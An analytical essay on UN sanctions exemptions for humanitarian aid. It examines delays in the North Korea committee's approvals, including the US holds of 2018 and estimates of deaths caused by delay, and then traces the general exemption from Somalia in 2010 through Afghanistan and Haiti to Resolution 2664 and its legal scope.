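Neither version of the guidance set the committee a deadline. In both, the committee undertook only to handle requests as quickly as possible and decide within a "reasonable timeframe". In 2020 it also promised an "expedited timeframe" for emergencies, but gave no number of days. The time limits for objections and holds come from the committee's general guidelines. The guidance on aid refers applicants to those guidelines without changing them. It does not require members to explain a hold or set a shorter time limit for holds on humanitarian requests.

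Every exemption also still needed all 15 committee members to consent, or at least not object. After 2002, UN staff could approve most civilian contracts for Iraq themselves, but for North Korea they only check that a direct application is complete and pass it to the committee.

The Council had written case-by-case review into paragraph 25, so the committee could not drop it. But the committee set its own deadlines and rules on holds, and it could have tightened them for aid. That would have required consensus, including the agreement of any members that wanted to keep their holds.

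American organisations also need a licence from the US Treasury for almost all shipments of aid, according to Debarre. An exemption does not oblige a bank to make a payment. The normal banking channel for aid organisations in North Korea had collapsed in September 2017, and their staff were carrying in large amounts of cash. In the 2020 text, the committee acknowledged an "urgent need" for a new channel and said it was working on one.

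### One request: thirty pumps and some steel pipe

Suppose a small European charity that has never applied for an exemption wants to send 30 petrol-driven water pumps and 3,000 metres of steel pipe to help a farming county cope with drought. FAO's 2022 request was for a similar project, with 30 pumps worth $10,500 and 3,000 metres of plastic pipe worth $21,000, so it is a good guide to what would happen under the 2020 rules.

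The charity first looks up the customs codes. Both the pumps (8413) and the steel pipe (chapter 73) need an exemption. Plastic pipe would not, so the charity should probably switch to it if the water pressure allows. This example assumes that the charity needs steel.

It then fills in the list of items, giving the code, specifications, quantity, value, purpose, shipping date and ports for each. FAO described its pumps as 5.5-kilowatt models that move 75 cubic metres of water an hour, for irrigation in a drought and drainage in a flood. They would cross from Dandong in China to Sinuiju in North Korea.

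The form asks for the make, model and manufacturer, which the charity may not know until it chooses a supplier. FAO left these boxes blank and explained that it would invite bids only after the committee approved the request. The guidance permits this if the applicant explains the gap and promises the details later. The charity could choose a supplier first, but it might then be committed to pumps that it could not deliver. If it leaves the boxes blank, a committee member may hold the request until the model is known, much as the United States held Iraqi pump contracts that did not state the materials.

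A covering letter explains which farms will get the pumps and why, who will pay whom, and who will check on the equipment afterwards. FAO proposed to pay suppliers outside the country by electronic transfer and to have its own staff and North Korea's agriculture ministry monitor the goods. A charity without staff in North Korea would have to plan visits, and the committee might find its monitoring less convincing.

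The charity sends the papers to its government, which may review them before forwarding them to the committee's chair for the no-objection procedure. FAO, which did not have to go through a government, wrote on 21 April 2022 and received approval on 6 May.

If a member does have doubts about the pipe, the committee can still approve the rest of the request. According to NK News, it once approved two projects of a French charity, Triangle Génération Humanitaire, while three others in the same request waited from February until August. Our charity might therefore get its pumps first. In Iraq before 2002, an objection to the pipe would have held up the pumps as well.

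The approval letter, signed by the chair, names the project and lists the goods in an attachment. It covers only the purchases and payments needed for those goods. The charity now has nine months (FAO got twelve) to choose suppliers, obtain any national licences and move everything across the border, in one shipment if possible. The committee still asked FAO to use one shipment if possible in 2022, although the revised guidance allowed up to three. If the chosen supplier can offer only a wider pipe than the one listed, the charity has to write to the committee again.

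## How long aid to North Korea waited, and what sped up approvals in 2019

FAO waited 15 days for permission to send its pumps in 2022, but in 2018 it would probably have waited for months. *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid*, an August 2019 analysis by Park, Kim and Jong in 38 North, puts the average wait for an exemption at 99 days in 2018 and 15 days in 2019. The number of requests the 1718 Committee approved under paragraph 25 also rose, from 15 in 2018 (according to the UN Security Council's annual report on the committee's work) to 38 in 2019 (according to NK News).

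The change in US policy in December 2018 is a better explanation for the faster approvals in 2019 than the guidance for applicants, which the committee adopted in August 2018. *The Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK*, a 2025 book chapter by Ryder, Ham and Park, says the guidance cut delays dramatically, but it misdates the guidance to April 2018. The mistake matters because some of the longest waits began after August.

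### What the averages leave out

The 99 days cover only requests that the committee approved. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) gives a fuller count for January 2018 to January 2019. The committee received 25 requests in those thirteen months and approved 16. Applicants withdrew two, and seven were still waiting. An average that ignores those nine requests probably makes 2018 look better than it was. (The Panel's 16 approvals are also hard to square with the committee's 15 for 2018 alone, since journalists counted eight more in January 2019. The two bodies must have counted differently.)

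The average for 2019 has a similar problem. In January 2019 the committee approved one request after 140 days and another after about two months, for a total of about 200 days. It approved only about ten requests in the first half of the year, and ten approvals averaging 15 days would total only 150 days. So 38 North must have counted only requests submitted in 2019, and its average would leave out any of these that were still on hold when the analysis came out.

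Ryder and colleagues, who include one of the 38 North authors, repeat both averages. But they also report a reduction of 71%, which would mean a starting average of about 52 days, not 99. The wait clearly fell a great deal, but this discrepancy makes the 99-day average less certain.

### Twenty-two delayed programmes

The Panel's report lists 22 aid programmes that the need for exemptions had held up. The information came from the UN agencies in North Korea, so the descriptions of harm are largely the applicants' own. The dates are more useful. Ten of the programmes had their approval by the end of January 2019:

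| Goods | Sent to a government | Sent to the committee | Approved | Days at the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk-processing equipment | 20 April 2018 | 12 June 2018 | 24 July 2018 | 42 |
| Refrigerators; maternity equipment | not needed (UN) | 31 August 2018 | 19 October 2018 | 49 |
| Parts for water systems; ambulances | not needed (UN) | 31 August 2018 | 18 January 2019 | 140 |
| Wheelchairs; tools for disabled workers; building materials for a shelter | 12 October 2018 | 3 January 2019 | 30 January 2019 | 27 |
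| Veterinary kits; equipment for serving yoghurt to children | 20 October 2018 | 15 January 2019 | 29 January 2019 | 14 |

Of the other twelve entries, one summarizes the whole water sector and one was a week-old request for heaters in vaccination clinics. The remaining ten had apparently not reached the committee. UN agencies had not yet submitted four of them. Charities had given the other six to a government, four of them in May 2018, but the Panel lists no date on which the committee received any of the six.

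The charities in the table that applied through governments waited longer for those governments than for the committee. The request for wheelchairs spent 83 days with a government and 27 with the committee. The request for veterinary kits spent 87 days with a government and 14 with the committee, for a total of 101. The Panel noted that a charity could neither see nor control when its government forwarded a request. 38 North's averages probably leave out the time requests spent with governments, since they are based on the committee's own records.

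Waiting also cost money. One UN agency ordered refrigerators for its health programme in May 2018, with grants that would expire in December. By the time the committee approved them in October, the price had risen from $2,400 to $2,994 each, so the agency bought 16 instead of 20. Even after approval, buying goods abroad took another six to eight months.

### The American holds of 2018

In November 2018, three months after the committee adopted the guidance, the United States was still delaying several requests, according to documents seen by the news agency AFP (Landry, *US delays UN approval of aid for North Korea*). Ireland had submitted a request in August for four projects of Concern Worldwide, its largest aid organisation, and the United States had asked for more time. Agrotec, an Italian company working for an EU food programme, wanted to send tractors and trailers. The International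 Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) had been waiting since June for a decision on a water and sanitation project.

Russia raised the delays at a closed meeting of the Council. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador, accused Russia of trying to win "brownie points" with North Korea.

Some holds had lasted as long as a year, according to a later AFP report carried by SABC News. That is longer than the committee's nine-month maximum, so either the committee did not enforce the limit or AFP counted time before the formal hold began.

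The dates in the table also suggest that the guidance did little to speed up approvals. The committee took 42 days to decide on the milk equipment before the guidance existed, and 49 and 140 days to decide on two requests submitted on the same day, three weeks after it was issued. These are only a few cases, and the committee may have needed time to get used to the new format. But the two later requests were subject to the same instructions, so something else must explain the difference between them.

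The Panel called the guidance a welcome step but found that aid organisations still ran into problems in its first five months. For example, they had to find suppliers and banks willing to commit before an exemption was granted.

### The release of January 2019

In December 2018 Stephen Biegun, the US envoy for North Korea, announced in Seoul that Washington would review its approach and speed up aid requests. The committee approved eight requests in January 2019, by AFP's count, although neither the guidance nor the rules on holds had changed.

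Four of the exemptions took effect on 18 January, according to NK News. They went to UNICEF, two American charities and a Canadian one. UNICEF's must be the request that had waited 140 days, since it was the only UN agency among the four. The shared date suggests that one government lifted several holds at once, as the United States did when it released 410 Iraqi contracts on a single day in 2001. NK News reports that Handicap International's exemption followed on 25 January, about two months after the charity applied.

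President Donald Trump was then preparing for a second summit with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, which failed in Hanoi in late February. Approvals nearly stopped afterwards. *Loosening the screws* (Burton 2019) counted ten in the first half of the year, which leaves about two for February to June, and eight more in July and August. If the committee's total of 38 counts approvals the same way, about 20 came in the last four months.

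Trump and Kim had met again at the border between the two Koreas on 30 June, so diplomacy may also explain the second rise. But North Korea's food shortages were getting worse that summer, which gave aid organisations more reason to apply and the committee more reason to agree. The quiet spring also has two possible explanations, since it could reflect new holds or few new requests.

At least one old request seems to have stayed pending through the spring. Agrotec still had no approval at the end of January. In August, O'Kane (2019) reported in *UN authorises N Korea sanctions exemptions for food aid* that the company had an exemption valid until 25 January 2020. Exemptions then normally lasted six months, so the committee probably decided in late July. If this was the request AFP had seen in November, approval took more than eight months. According to NK News, the German charity Welthungerhilfe,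 which was also waiting in January, got only one of the seven exemptions it originally requested.

Chinese customs data show that more goods did cross the border in 2019. When the UN Panel of Experts (2020) asked China about its exports of metals, vehicles and machinery to North Korea, China answered that they were exempted goods for aid organisations. These exports rose from about $0.5 million in the last nine months of 2018 to $1.5 million in the first nine months of 2019. Nearly three-quarters of the 2019 goods crossed between June and August, which roughly fits a release in January followed by the usual months of buying and shipping.

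Procedure probably explains little of the faster approvals, though perhaps more of the rise in their number. South Korean charities had rarely applied for exemptions before the second half of 2018, according to KIHASA, a South Korean research institute. More applicants would have meant more approvals even if the committee had worked no faster. Written instructions may have encouraged some charities to apply, and complete applications gave members fewer excuses to ask questions. But approvals jumped in January 2019 after a decision in Washington, and they included requests that had been with the committee for months under the same guidance.

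### Diversion or pressure

Haley explained the delays by saying that the United States was "going to take our time" over each request to make sure the goods reached people in need and not the government. American officials also worried that North Korea might use the goods in its weapons programmes.

For some goods this was a reasonable concern. According to the Panel's 2019 report, a UN member state said that North Korea had assembled an intercontinental missile at a truck factory. The example shows how little the country separates civilian industry from military work, though it did not involve stolen aid. Tractors and steel bars would be useful for both, and tractors were among the goods that waited longest.

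Concern about diversion is a less convincing reason for the delay to other goods that the United States let through in January, including 300 steel milk cans, 500 bicycles for Red Cross volunteers and 18 trampolines for a project to help disabled children. If diversion had been its only concern, the United States could have cleared the trampolines quickly.

A Red Cross official told AFP that 40% of North Koreans lacked safe water. The official said that water projects save lives and stop disease from spreading, and that a definition of humanitarian work that excluded them would hurt very vulnerable people. This is a good argument against counting only food and medicine as aid. It doesn't answer Haley's point, because a pump that a village badly needs could still be worth stealing. A monitoring plan, which every applicant already had to supply, would answer her better.

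The timing is the strongest evidence against the American explanation. Concern about diversion probably explains some of the holds on vehicles and machinery, but not why so many requests became acceptable in the same few weeks. In its account of the release, AFP mentioned a change of policy before a summit but no new safeguards. In November Haley had said that the United States would not "get rid of the stick" because North Korea had done nothing to earn it. She was talking about sanctions in general, so the remark doesn't prove that Washington held up aid to apply pressure.

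### The estimate of 4,000 deaths

38 North estimated that about 4,000 people died in 2018 because aid programmes were underfunded or delayed. It attributed 535 of the deaths (13%) to the exemption process and the rest to lack of funding.

Park, Kim and Jong began with the UN's plans for the year in food, nutrition, health, and water and sanitation. For each programme, they subtracted the number of people reached from the number planned, then estimated how many of those left out died for lack of the aid. For example, the UN had planned to reach 341,500 pregnant women with emergency birth kits and reached 3,750. Drawing on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that the kits would have cut deaths among the women who went without by 32.2%, and among their newborns by 35.5%.

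To separate out the delays, they assumed that every programme ran at half capacity while it waited for an exemption, and that the wait was 99 days. Half of 99 days is 13.56% of a year. Applying that share to each group of deaths and rounding down gives exactly the published total:

| Group | Estimated deaths | 13.56% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Young children with severe acute malnutrition | 1,650 | 223 |
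| Young children short of vitamin A | 343 | 46 |
| People without clean water and sanitation | 703 | 95 |
| Newborns whose mothers had no birth kit | 1,200 | 162 |
| Mothers without a birth kit | 72 | 9 |
| Total | 3,968 | 535 |

38 North gives only the 95 and the 535 in the last column. The calculation also seems to explain why Jung (2019), in *Humanitarian aid to North Korea should continue*, reported a conflicting 223 deaths from delays, which matches the figure for malnourished children alone.

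The figure of 535 is a fixed share of a larger estimate, and was not found by tracing late shipments to the people who needed them. It changes in proportion to how much capacity the programmes lost while waiting and how long they waited on average, both of which are uncertain. It would be about 270 if the waiting programmes had run at three-quarters of capacity, and about 1,070 if they had stopped completely. With an average wait of 52 days instead of 99, it would be about 280.

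Applying the same share to every programme is also doubtful. Food and medicine did not need exemptions, so vitamin A capsules may not have waited at all, although many organisations applied for everything to be safe. Two types of birth kit appear on the Panel's list of delayed aid, but in January 2019 the UN agency had not yet sent its request for them to the committee. The committee's 99 days can't have delayed those kits, though preparing the application may have.

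The paper describes its estimate as rough and intended to change how people think about sanctions, not to give an exact count. It also calls the estimate a minimum, because it leaves out charities' programmes, customs delays, the loss of the banking channel, and most effects on anyone over five. Those omissions mean the true toll may well be higher, but they do not make 535 a minimum, because the assumption of half capacity could be too high or too low.

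The larger claim, that lack of money mattered far more than delay, is easier to believe. The UN asked for $111 million for North Korea in 2018 and received $27.2 million. Sanctions may have contributed to this shortfall as well. Ryder and colleagues found that UN programmes failed to raise 57% of the money they asked for in 2011 to 2014, and 73% in 2016 to 2018, when governments were adding many more names to their sanctions lists. This is only a correlation, and donors had other reasons to dislike North Korea in those years. Approvals sped up in 2019, but donors still gave just 27% of what the UN asked for, only a slightly larger share than in 2018.

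### The Panel's two proposals

In March 2019 the Panel recommended that the committee limit how long it discusses each aid request, and that small groups of members meet regularly to deal with humanitarian questions. It also recommended whitelisting harmless items that fall under the trade ban in paragraph 7, so that aid organisations could ship them without applying for an exemption.

The time limit would have changed less than one might expect, since holds already had deadlines. A shorter limit would help when members are slow or short of staff, but a member that wants to refuse could still block a request unless the committee also required more than one objection.

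With a whitelist, the listed goods would no longer have needed the committee's approval. The Panel published a long table of goods that aid organisations had suggested for the list, including shovels, water filters, sprayers for malaria control and solar panels. Some of these, such as syringes and X-ray machines, have customs codes outside the banned chapters, but aid organisations could not be sure that they were allowed. The committee had given UNICEF an exemption for X-ray machines in October 2018, and the Panel took this to mean that the machines' metal and electronic parts brought them under the ban.

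The Panel also explained why the list would be hard to write. A rig for drilling village wells shares its six-digit customs code with every other machine for boring and sinking, so a whitelist based on codes could let in tunnelling equipment. Tractor spare parts fall under many codes. The drafters would have had to describe products in words, as the Council did for Iraq in 2002. But the list could have been much shorter, because it would have covered only humanitarian shipments and not ordinary trade.

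The committee appears to have adopted neither proposal. Its revised guidance of November 2020 took up some of the Panel's smaller suggestions but still set no deadline for decisions. Ryder and colleagues describe a two-day process for COVID-19 aid that is not in the published text. They also report that aid organisations and a UN human rights investigator were still asking for a whitelist in 2022.

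A third recommendation, that the UN assess how sanctions affected civilians, made slightly more progress. In April 2019 Russia wanted the Council to request regular reports on these effects from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. Disagreement over this delayed the renewal of the Panel's mandate for several weeks. Members agreed that OCHA would brief the committee every six months, according to Security Council Report. The UN had still not carried out a formal assessment when Ryder and colleagues wrote their chapter.

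It is not public which members opposed the whitelist or whether the committee ever came close to agreeing on one, but a single objection would have been enough to block it. Without a whitelist, approvals stayed fast only as long as no member chose to slow them down, as the United States did again in 2025.

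## From Somalia to all sanctions regimes, 2010 to 2022

In 2010 the Council created a standing exemption from its Somalia asset freeze, so that single members could not hold up aid payments. It wrote similar exemptions for Afghanistan in 2021 and Haiti in 2022, and in December 2022 it extended the exemption to every UN asset freeze.

### Somalia: permission for twelve months

Resolution 1844 of 2008 froze the assets of people and groups that threatened peace in Somalia or obstructed aid there. The most important of these groups was al-Shabaab, an Islamist force that was linked to al-Qaeda and controlled most of the south. Aid organisations could hardly work there without giving it money or goods. Armed groups "taxed" convoys at checkpoints or took part of the cargo, and some agencies routinely paid local authorities for protection. If the authority or the men at the checkpoint belonged to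 a group under sanctions, the payment could breach the freeze.

The Council dealt with this on 19 March 2010 in Resolution 1916, which it adopted unanimously in a five-minute meeting. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Group Monitoring Weapons Bans in Somalia, Eritrea* (2010) gives the text. For twelve months, paragraph 5 exempted from the freeze payments needed for the timely delivery of "urgently needed humanitarian assistance in Somalia". The exemption covered only UN agencies, humanitarian organisations with observer status at the UN General Assembly (such as the International Committee of the Red Cross), and their implementing partners, the mostly local groups that hand out the aid.

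The Council was cautious. It planned to review the exemption every 120 days, and asked the UN's aid coordinator for Somalia to report at the same interval on how the exemption was working and on any misuse of aid. It also said the exemption was "without prejudice" to aid programmes elsewhere, presumably to stop lawyers from inferring that aid was illegal in countries without one.

### How much food went missing

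Nine days earlier, the Council had received a report that up to half of the food aid in Somalia never reached the people it was meant for. The UN's *Report of the Monitoring Group on Somalia* (2010) described how the fraud worked. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, hired Somali businessmen to transport the food and local organisations to distribute it. It paid a transporter once the local organisation had certified the delivery, so the two could sell the food and split the proceeds. In some cases the same people controlled both.

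People involved in the deliveries told the investigators roughly how a diverted consignment was shared out. About 30% went to the local organisation and WFP's own local staff, 10% to the transporter, and 5 to 10% to the armed group in control of the area. On these figures, armed groups got between a ninth and a fifth of what was stolen. Most of the loss was ordinary fraud, which an asset freeze on al-Shabaab would not have prevented. (Armed groups could also profit indirectly, because some contractors passed money on to them.)

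The Council responded to this report by relaxing the freeze. If armed groups were taking a share of the food, the organisations that supplied it faced legal risk, and the report made that risk much more obvious.

The estimate was weak. Mark Bowden, the UN's aid coordinator for Somalia, complained on 23 March that it rested on hearsay rather than documentation. He gave no alternative figure, but WFP's internal investigators estimated that about 10% of the food distributed each month in Mogadishu and the nearby Afgooye area ended up in markets, because families sold part of their rations to buy sugar and tea.

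The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report of the External Auditor on WFP Operations in Somalia* (2011) found that this lower figure was poorly supported too. WFP had relied on a few days of monitoring and a small sample, which included one large market where only six shops had WFP food. Later monitoring did not support the claim that all the food on sale came from families. The audit confirmed some of the other allegations, at least in part. Three contractors had received 81% of WFP's transport business in 2008 and 66% in 2009, whereas the Monitoring Group had put the 2009 share at 80%. WFP had also found, and acted on, a conflict of interest between a transporter and the organisation that certified its deliveries.

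So nobody knew how much aid was being diverted when the exemption began, and the reports the Council had asked for were unlikely to settle the question. UN officials wrote 17 between July 2010 and October 2022, with three in the first year but only one a year from late 2014. They described the obstacles to aid in areas under al-Shabaab's influence and the safeguards against misuse. The report of March 2014, for example, drew on a survey of the aid agencies in Somalia and on information from the UN's risk management unit there. Much of the evidence about the exemption thus came from the people relying on it, who were a reasonable source on obstacles and safeguards but a poor one on how much aid was diverted.

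### From twelve months to no end date

The Council kept the exemption anyway, finding in November 2010 that it was still necessary. UN News' *Somalia* (2010) reported this finding but mistakenly described the exemption as one from the arms embargo. UN News (2011) reported the first renewal, in Resolution 1972 of March 2011, and further renewals followed until 2020.

The exemption was already more than a year old when the UN declared the Somali famine in July 2011. Crystal (2023), in *Landmark UN Humanitarian Sanctions Exemption Is a Massive Win*, nevertheless presents it as a response to the famine, which killed 258,000 people. The timing shows how little the exemption could do alone. Crystal also reports that aid organisations still feared prosecution under American sanctions and counter-terrorism law, which the Council's decision did not change. Al-Shabaab, which had accused aid agencies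 of spying and looted their offices, was another obstacle.

In November 2020, Resolution 2551 removed the exemption's time limit, though the yearly reports continued. Until then, any permanent member could have ended the exemption by vetoing its renewal. Afterwards, ending it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

### Afghanistan and Haiti: from urgent aid to basic needs

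The Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021. UN sanctions had targeted them since 1999, and many people on the sanctions list now held government posts. An aid organisation that paid tax or an electricity bill could be giving money to a ministry run by someone on the list. By October, more than 22 million Afghans, over half the population, faced crisis or emergency levels of hunger.

In December 2021 the Council adopted Resolution 2615, which permitted "humanitarian assistance and other activities that support basic human needs in Afghanistan". The Somalia exemption covered only "urgently needed" aid. Flour for a starving district would qualify under either. Nurses' wages at a public hospital, or repairs to a town's water system, are harder to describe as urgent aid, but they clearly support basic human needs.

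Haiti followed in October 2022, when Resolution 2653 created a freeze aimed at the country's gangs. The table compares the three exemptions.

| | Somalia (Resolution 1916, 2010) | Afghanistan (Resolution 2615, 2021) | Haiti (Resolution 2653, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Urgently needed aid | Aid and other activities that support basic human needs | Urgently needed aid and other activities that support basic human needs |
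| What it permits | Payments and economic resources | Payments and their processing, economic resources, goods and services | Payments and economic resources |
| Who can use it | UN bodies, observer organisations and their partners | No restriction stated | As for Somalia, with partners explicitly including charities in the UN's aid plan for Haiti |
| End date | After twelve months | None | None |

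The Afghan exemption was the broadest. It named no organisations, so a small charity with no UN connection could use it, and its mention of the "processing" of payments was directly relevant to banks. For Haiti, the Council again listed organisations but kept the reference to basic human needs. It also put the exemption in the same resolution as the freeze, so aid organisations did not have to wait for an exemption as they had in Somalia and Afghanistan.

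Sidlowski (2022), in *This UN Security Council resolution is a win for humanitarians*, counts more precedents, including Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo. These were probably statements that the sanctions were not intended to harm civilians. The Council had been adding such statements to most of its sanctions since 2021, but they do not permit anything by themselves, as aid organisations in North Korea had found.

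### The evidence from aid organisations

Aid organisations had been asking for a general rule for more than ten years. Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict published a pilot survey on counter-terrorism measures and aid in 2017. In 2021 InterAction, an alliance of American aid organisations, published a study of the same subject that described operational, financial, security, legal and reputational risks for aid workers and their employers.

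Much of the harm came from the caution of banks and charities rather than from the terms of the sanctions. A bank earns little from a charity's transfers and risks a large fine if one of them reaches a designated person, so it may refuse the transfer or close the account. The charity then can't pay its staff or suppliers. Crystal found that even an official licence could backfire, because some banks took it as a sign that the charity's work was barely legal. Charities also avoided some activities and local partners because they were unsure what the rules allowed.

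Most of this evidence came from organisations that wanted the exemption, so it is better at showing what kinds of problem existed than how common they were. It also dealt largely with counter-terrorism measures in general, including national criminal laws, which a UN exemption from asset freezes would leave in place. But the argument about banks doesn't depend on exact numbers. If banks refuse lawful payments because the rules are unclear and differ from country to country, a single clear rule should help at least somewhat.

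### Why the United States changed its mind

The United States had been among the governments most reluctant to accept a general exemption. The Global Observatory's *Milestone in the Security Council* (2022), an analysis by two sanctions researchers, says the US changed its position because other foreign policy priorities had overtaken counter-terrorism.

The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, gave a different account before the vote. She said her government had consulted the UN and aid organisations. It had already issued licences for aid under its own sanctions, explained the rules to banks and offered letters to clarify them. The organisations said these steps had helped a great deal but UN sanctions still got in the way. They asked for "a clear, standard carveout" from all UN sanctions.

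Both accounts are plausible. The consultations explain what the United States proposed, and the change in priorities explains why it was willing to consider requests it had heard for years. It also had less to give up than before, because it had already licensed much of this work itself.

In February 2022, at a debate Russia had organised as Council president, China proposed a standing exemption for certain aid agencies and types of aid. The UN's relief chief, Martin Griffiths, cited the Afghan exemption that month as a way to get aid to those at greatest risk, according to the United Nations' *2022 Round-Up*. With rivals pressing for a similar rule, the United States may have preferred to write the rule itself. It drafted the text with Ireland, an elected member whose term ended that December.

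The hardest question was whether the exemption should cover the sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida. Several permanent members had resisted this for years because they feared that aid would benefit terrorists. Many governments were unwilling to add al-Shabaab to the ISIL and Al-Qaida list because the exemption for Somalia would not have applied to a freeze under that list, and the listing would probably have harmed aid.

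The drafters applied the exemption to the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions, but only for two years at first, after which the Council would decide whether to extend it. Russia obtained language on assessing humanitarian effects before the Council imposes sanctions, and a request that the Secretary-General report on the unintended harm sanctions cause. According to The Global Observatory, few people had expected the Council to agree on any such resolution at the time, let alone one that covered ISIL and Al-Qaida. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Council could barely agree on many other subjects.

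### The vote of 9 December 2022

The Council adopted Resolution 2664 by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining. Fifty-three countries sponsored it. The resolution replaced the exemptions for Somalia and Haiti but left the broader one for Afghanistan in force, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022).

India alone could have blocked an exemption for a single project in a sanctions committee, but it could not have stopped the Council from exempting thousands of projects, even by voting against the resolution.

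India's ambassador, Ruchira Kamboj, spoke of "proven instances" in which terrorist groups had exploited humanitarian exemptions. According to the meeting's record (UN Security Council, *General issues relating to sanctions*, 2022), she named no group but said that some in India's neighbourhood had reinvented themselves as charities to evade sanctions, raise money and recruit fighters. India had wanted stronger reporting requirements and a more active role for the experts who monitor the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions, and regretted that the text did not fully address these concerns.

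The resolution partly addresses India's concern because it protects only listed kinds of organisation, so a group can't qualify just by calling itself a charity. But the list includes implementing partners, which is its weak point. In Somalia, according to the Monitoring Group, local partners and WFP's local staff took the largest share of the stolen food. India's concern is therefore strongest where a large, reputable agency hands its supplies to a small organisation it cannot easily check.

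Russia and China voted in favour but complained that the resolution did not cover sanctions that individual countries impose on their own. Russia's representative said that banks, insurers and shippers were refusing to handle aid that the Council allowed, and gave North Korea as an example. China's representative, Geng Shuang, called unilateral sanctions the greatest legal and political risk to aid agencies.

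Crystal considers their motives self-interested, since both countries were under American sanctions, but accepts the broader point. Experience with the earlier exemptions supports it. Four months after the Council exempted aid to Afghanistan, the UN's human rights office saw "no significant progress" in the flow of money, and mainly blamed cautious banks and the American freeze on Afghan state assets. North Korea was a weaker example for Russia, because the UN's own trade bans, which Russia had voted for, were also delaying aid there.

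Geng also warned that the exemption must not become a reason to keep sanctions that the Council should have changed long ago. This could happen, because harm to civilians is one of the strongest arguments for lifting sanctions, and an exemption that reduces the harm weakens that argument. Albania saw much the same effect as an advantage, and said the resolution would make sanctions more effective and more legitimate.

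Mohamed Abushahab, the representative of the United Arab Emirates, worried that "some genuine humanitarian organizations may be left out" of the list of protected organisations, and asked for regular reviews. He had mentioned his own country's many charities, so this was partly a national concern. A charity delivering rice with no link to the UN or the Red Cross could still breach an asset freeze by paying a road toll that a UN convoy may lawfully pay. The resolution allows each sanctions committee to add such charities to the list, but a single member can block an addition.

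## What Resolution 2664 permits and what it leaves prohibited

Resolution 2664 permits payments and supplies for aid work that would otherwise breach a UN asset freeze, provided that the work is done by one of the kinds of organisation the resolution names. Nobody has to ask a sanctions committee first or notify it, according to Global Sanctions' legal reference page *UN licensing*. Paragraph 1 contains the exemption, and the other six paragraphs set out a time limit, the safeguards and the exemption's relation to other resolutions. Konstandakis's *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime* reproduces all seven for law students.

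### Paragraph 1: payments, goods and services

Paragraph 1 permits processing a payment as well as making it, so when a charity pays rent to a designated landlord, the exemption protects both the charity and the bank that processes the transfer. The paragraph also lists "goods and services" separately from "economic resources", a term that could already include most goods. If every phrase in the resolution is meant to add something, "goods and services" must also cover services such as legal advice for a charity or medical training for its staff.

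The paragraph does not say outright that a designated person may benefit from these payments. The sanctions committee for Libya does, in the United Nations' *Implementation Assistance Notice # 7* (2023), its guidance to governments on the exemption. (The North Korea guidance for applicants happens to have the same number.)

The exemption does not release anything that a designated person already owns. Paragraph 1 begins by preserving the duty to freeze such property, so a bank must keep a listed minister's savings frozen even while it transfers a charity's electricity payment to the ministry. This wording makes it hard to support the argument that governments must unfreeze a designated party's money when that party needs it to help deliver aid, for example if a listed company owns the only cold store in a city and cannot pay for its power.

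The paragraph also leaves unclear who must be on the list of organisations. It permits payments and supplies necessary for aid "by the United Nations" and the other listed bodies. "By" could refer to the payments, so that only the listed bodies may make them, or to the aid, so that anyone may pay or sell as long as a listed body delivers it. The narrower reading would leave out the banks and suppliers whose caution had caused much of the trouble. The Secretary-General's report on the resolution, the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2664 (2022)* (2023), takes the wider reading and extends the permission to the organisations' "donors, banks, suppliers and others".

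### The organisations on the list

The aid itself must come from one of these:

- the UN, including its programmes, funds and specialised agencies
- other international organisations
- humanitarian organisations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, and their members
- "bilaterally or multilaterally funded" charities that take part in a UN response plan, another UN appeal or a "cluster", which is a group of organisations that OCHA coordinates
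- employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of all these, "while and to the extent that they are acting in those capacities"
- others that a sanctions committee adds

The table applies the list to some typical cases.

| Who does the work | Covered? |
|---|---|
| UNICEF | Yes |
| A national Red Cross society | Yes, as a member of an observer organisation |
| A charity with a government grant that takes part in a UN response plan | Yes |
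| A local clinic, for work under a UNICEF grant | Yes |
| The same clinic, for a separate project that local businesses pay for | No |
| A charity with only private donors and no covered partner | No |
| A government's own aid agency, delivering food itself | Not on the list |

To qualify in its own right, a charity must take part in a UN plan, appeal or cluster and receive funding from one or more governments, directly or through an international body. Read literally, this excludes a charity that takes part in a cluster but relies entirely on private donations. It is hard to see why that charity's payments should be riskier than those of a charity with a government grant. The drafters may have counted on government donors to check the accounts of the charities they fund.

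A government aid agency can rely on the exemption when it funds an organisation on the resolution's list of aid providers, because donors are covered. If the agency delivers food itself, it may not be exempt, because the list does not clearly include government agencies. Similarly, a company can sell rice to a charity on the list but cannot use the exemption to run its own relief project.

Banks may check customers against any list of this kind and turn away those whose status is unclear. When the Council adopted the resolution, the UAE Mission to the UN saw "some potential for overcompliance", which means refusing more than the rules require. The committees could reduce this risk by adding organisations, but they are not obliged to, and paragraph 1 sets no criteria or deadline for doing so.

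### "Necessary" and "basic human needs"

The payment or supply must be "necessary" either for the timely delivery of humanitarian assistance or to support "other activities that support basic ...". The word "timely" applies only to humanitarian assistance, so a non-urgent project, such as a two-year repair of a town's sewers, can qualify under the second purpose.

The resolution does not define "necessary". On a strict reading, a charity may pay a designated person only if it has no other way to do the work. The United Nations report gives this reading some support by describing the exemption as an assurance for organisations that have "no alternative" to dealing with people under sanctions. On a looser reading, a payment is allowed if the work reasonably calls for it.

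The looser reading seems better. In the preamble, the Council says it wants "clarity to ensure the continuation of humanitarian activities". A strict test would provide little clarity, because a bank in Geneva cannot tell whether a charity in Yemen could have rented a different warehouse. In paragraph 3, the Council also asks organisations to minimise the benefits that designated people receive. This request would add little if paragraph 1 already ruled out every avoidable payment. A cautious organisation will still record the alternatives it considered, since a prosecutor or a donor may take the stricter view.

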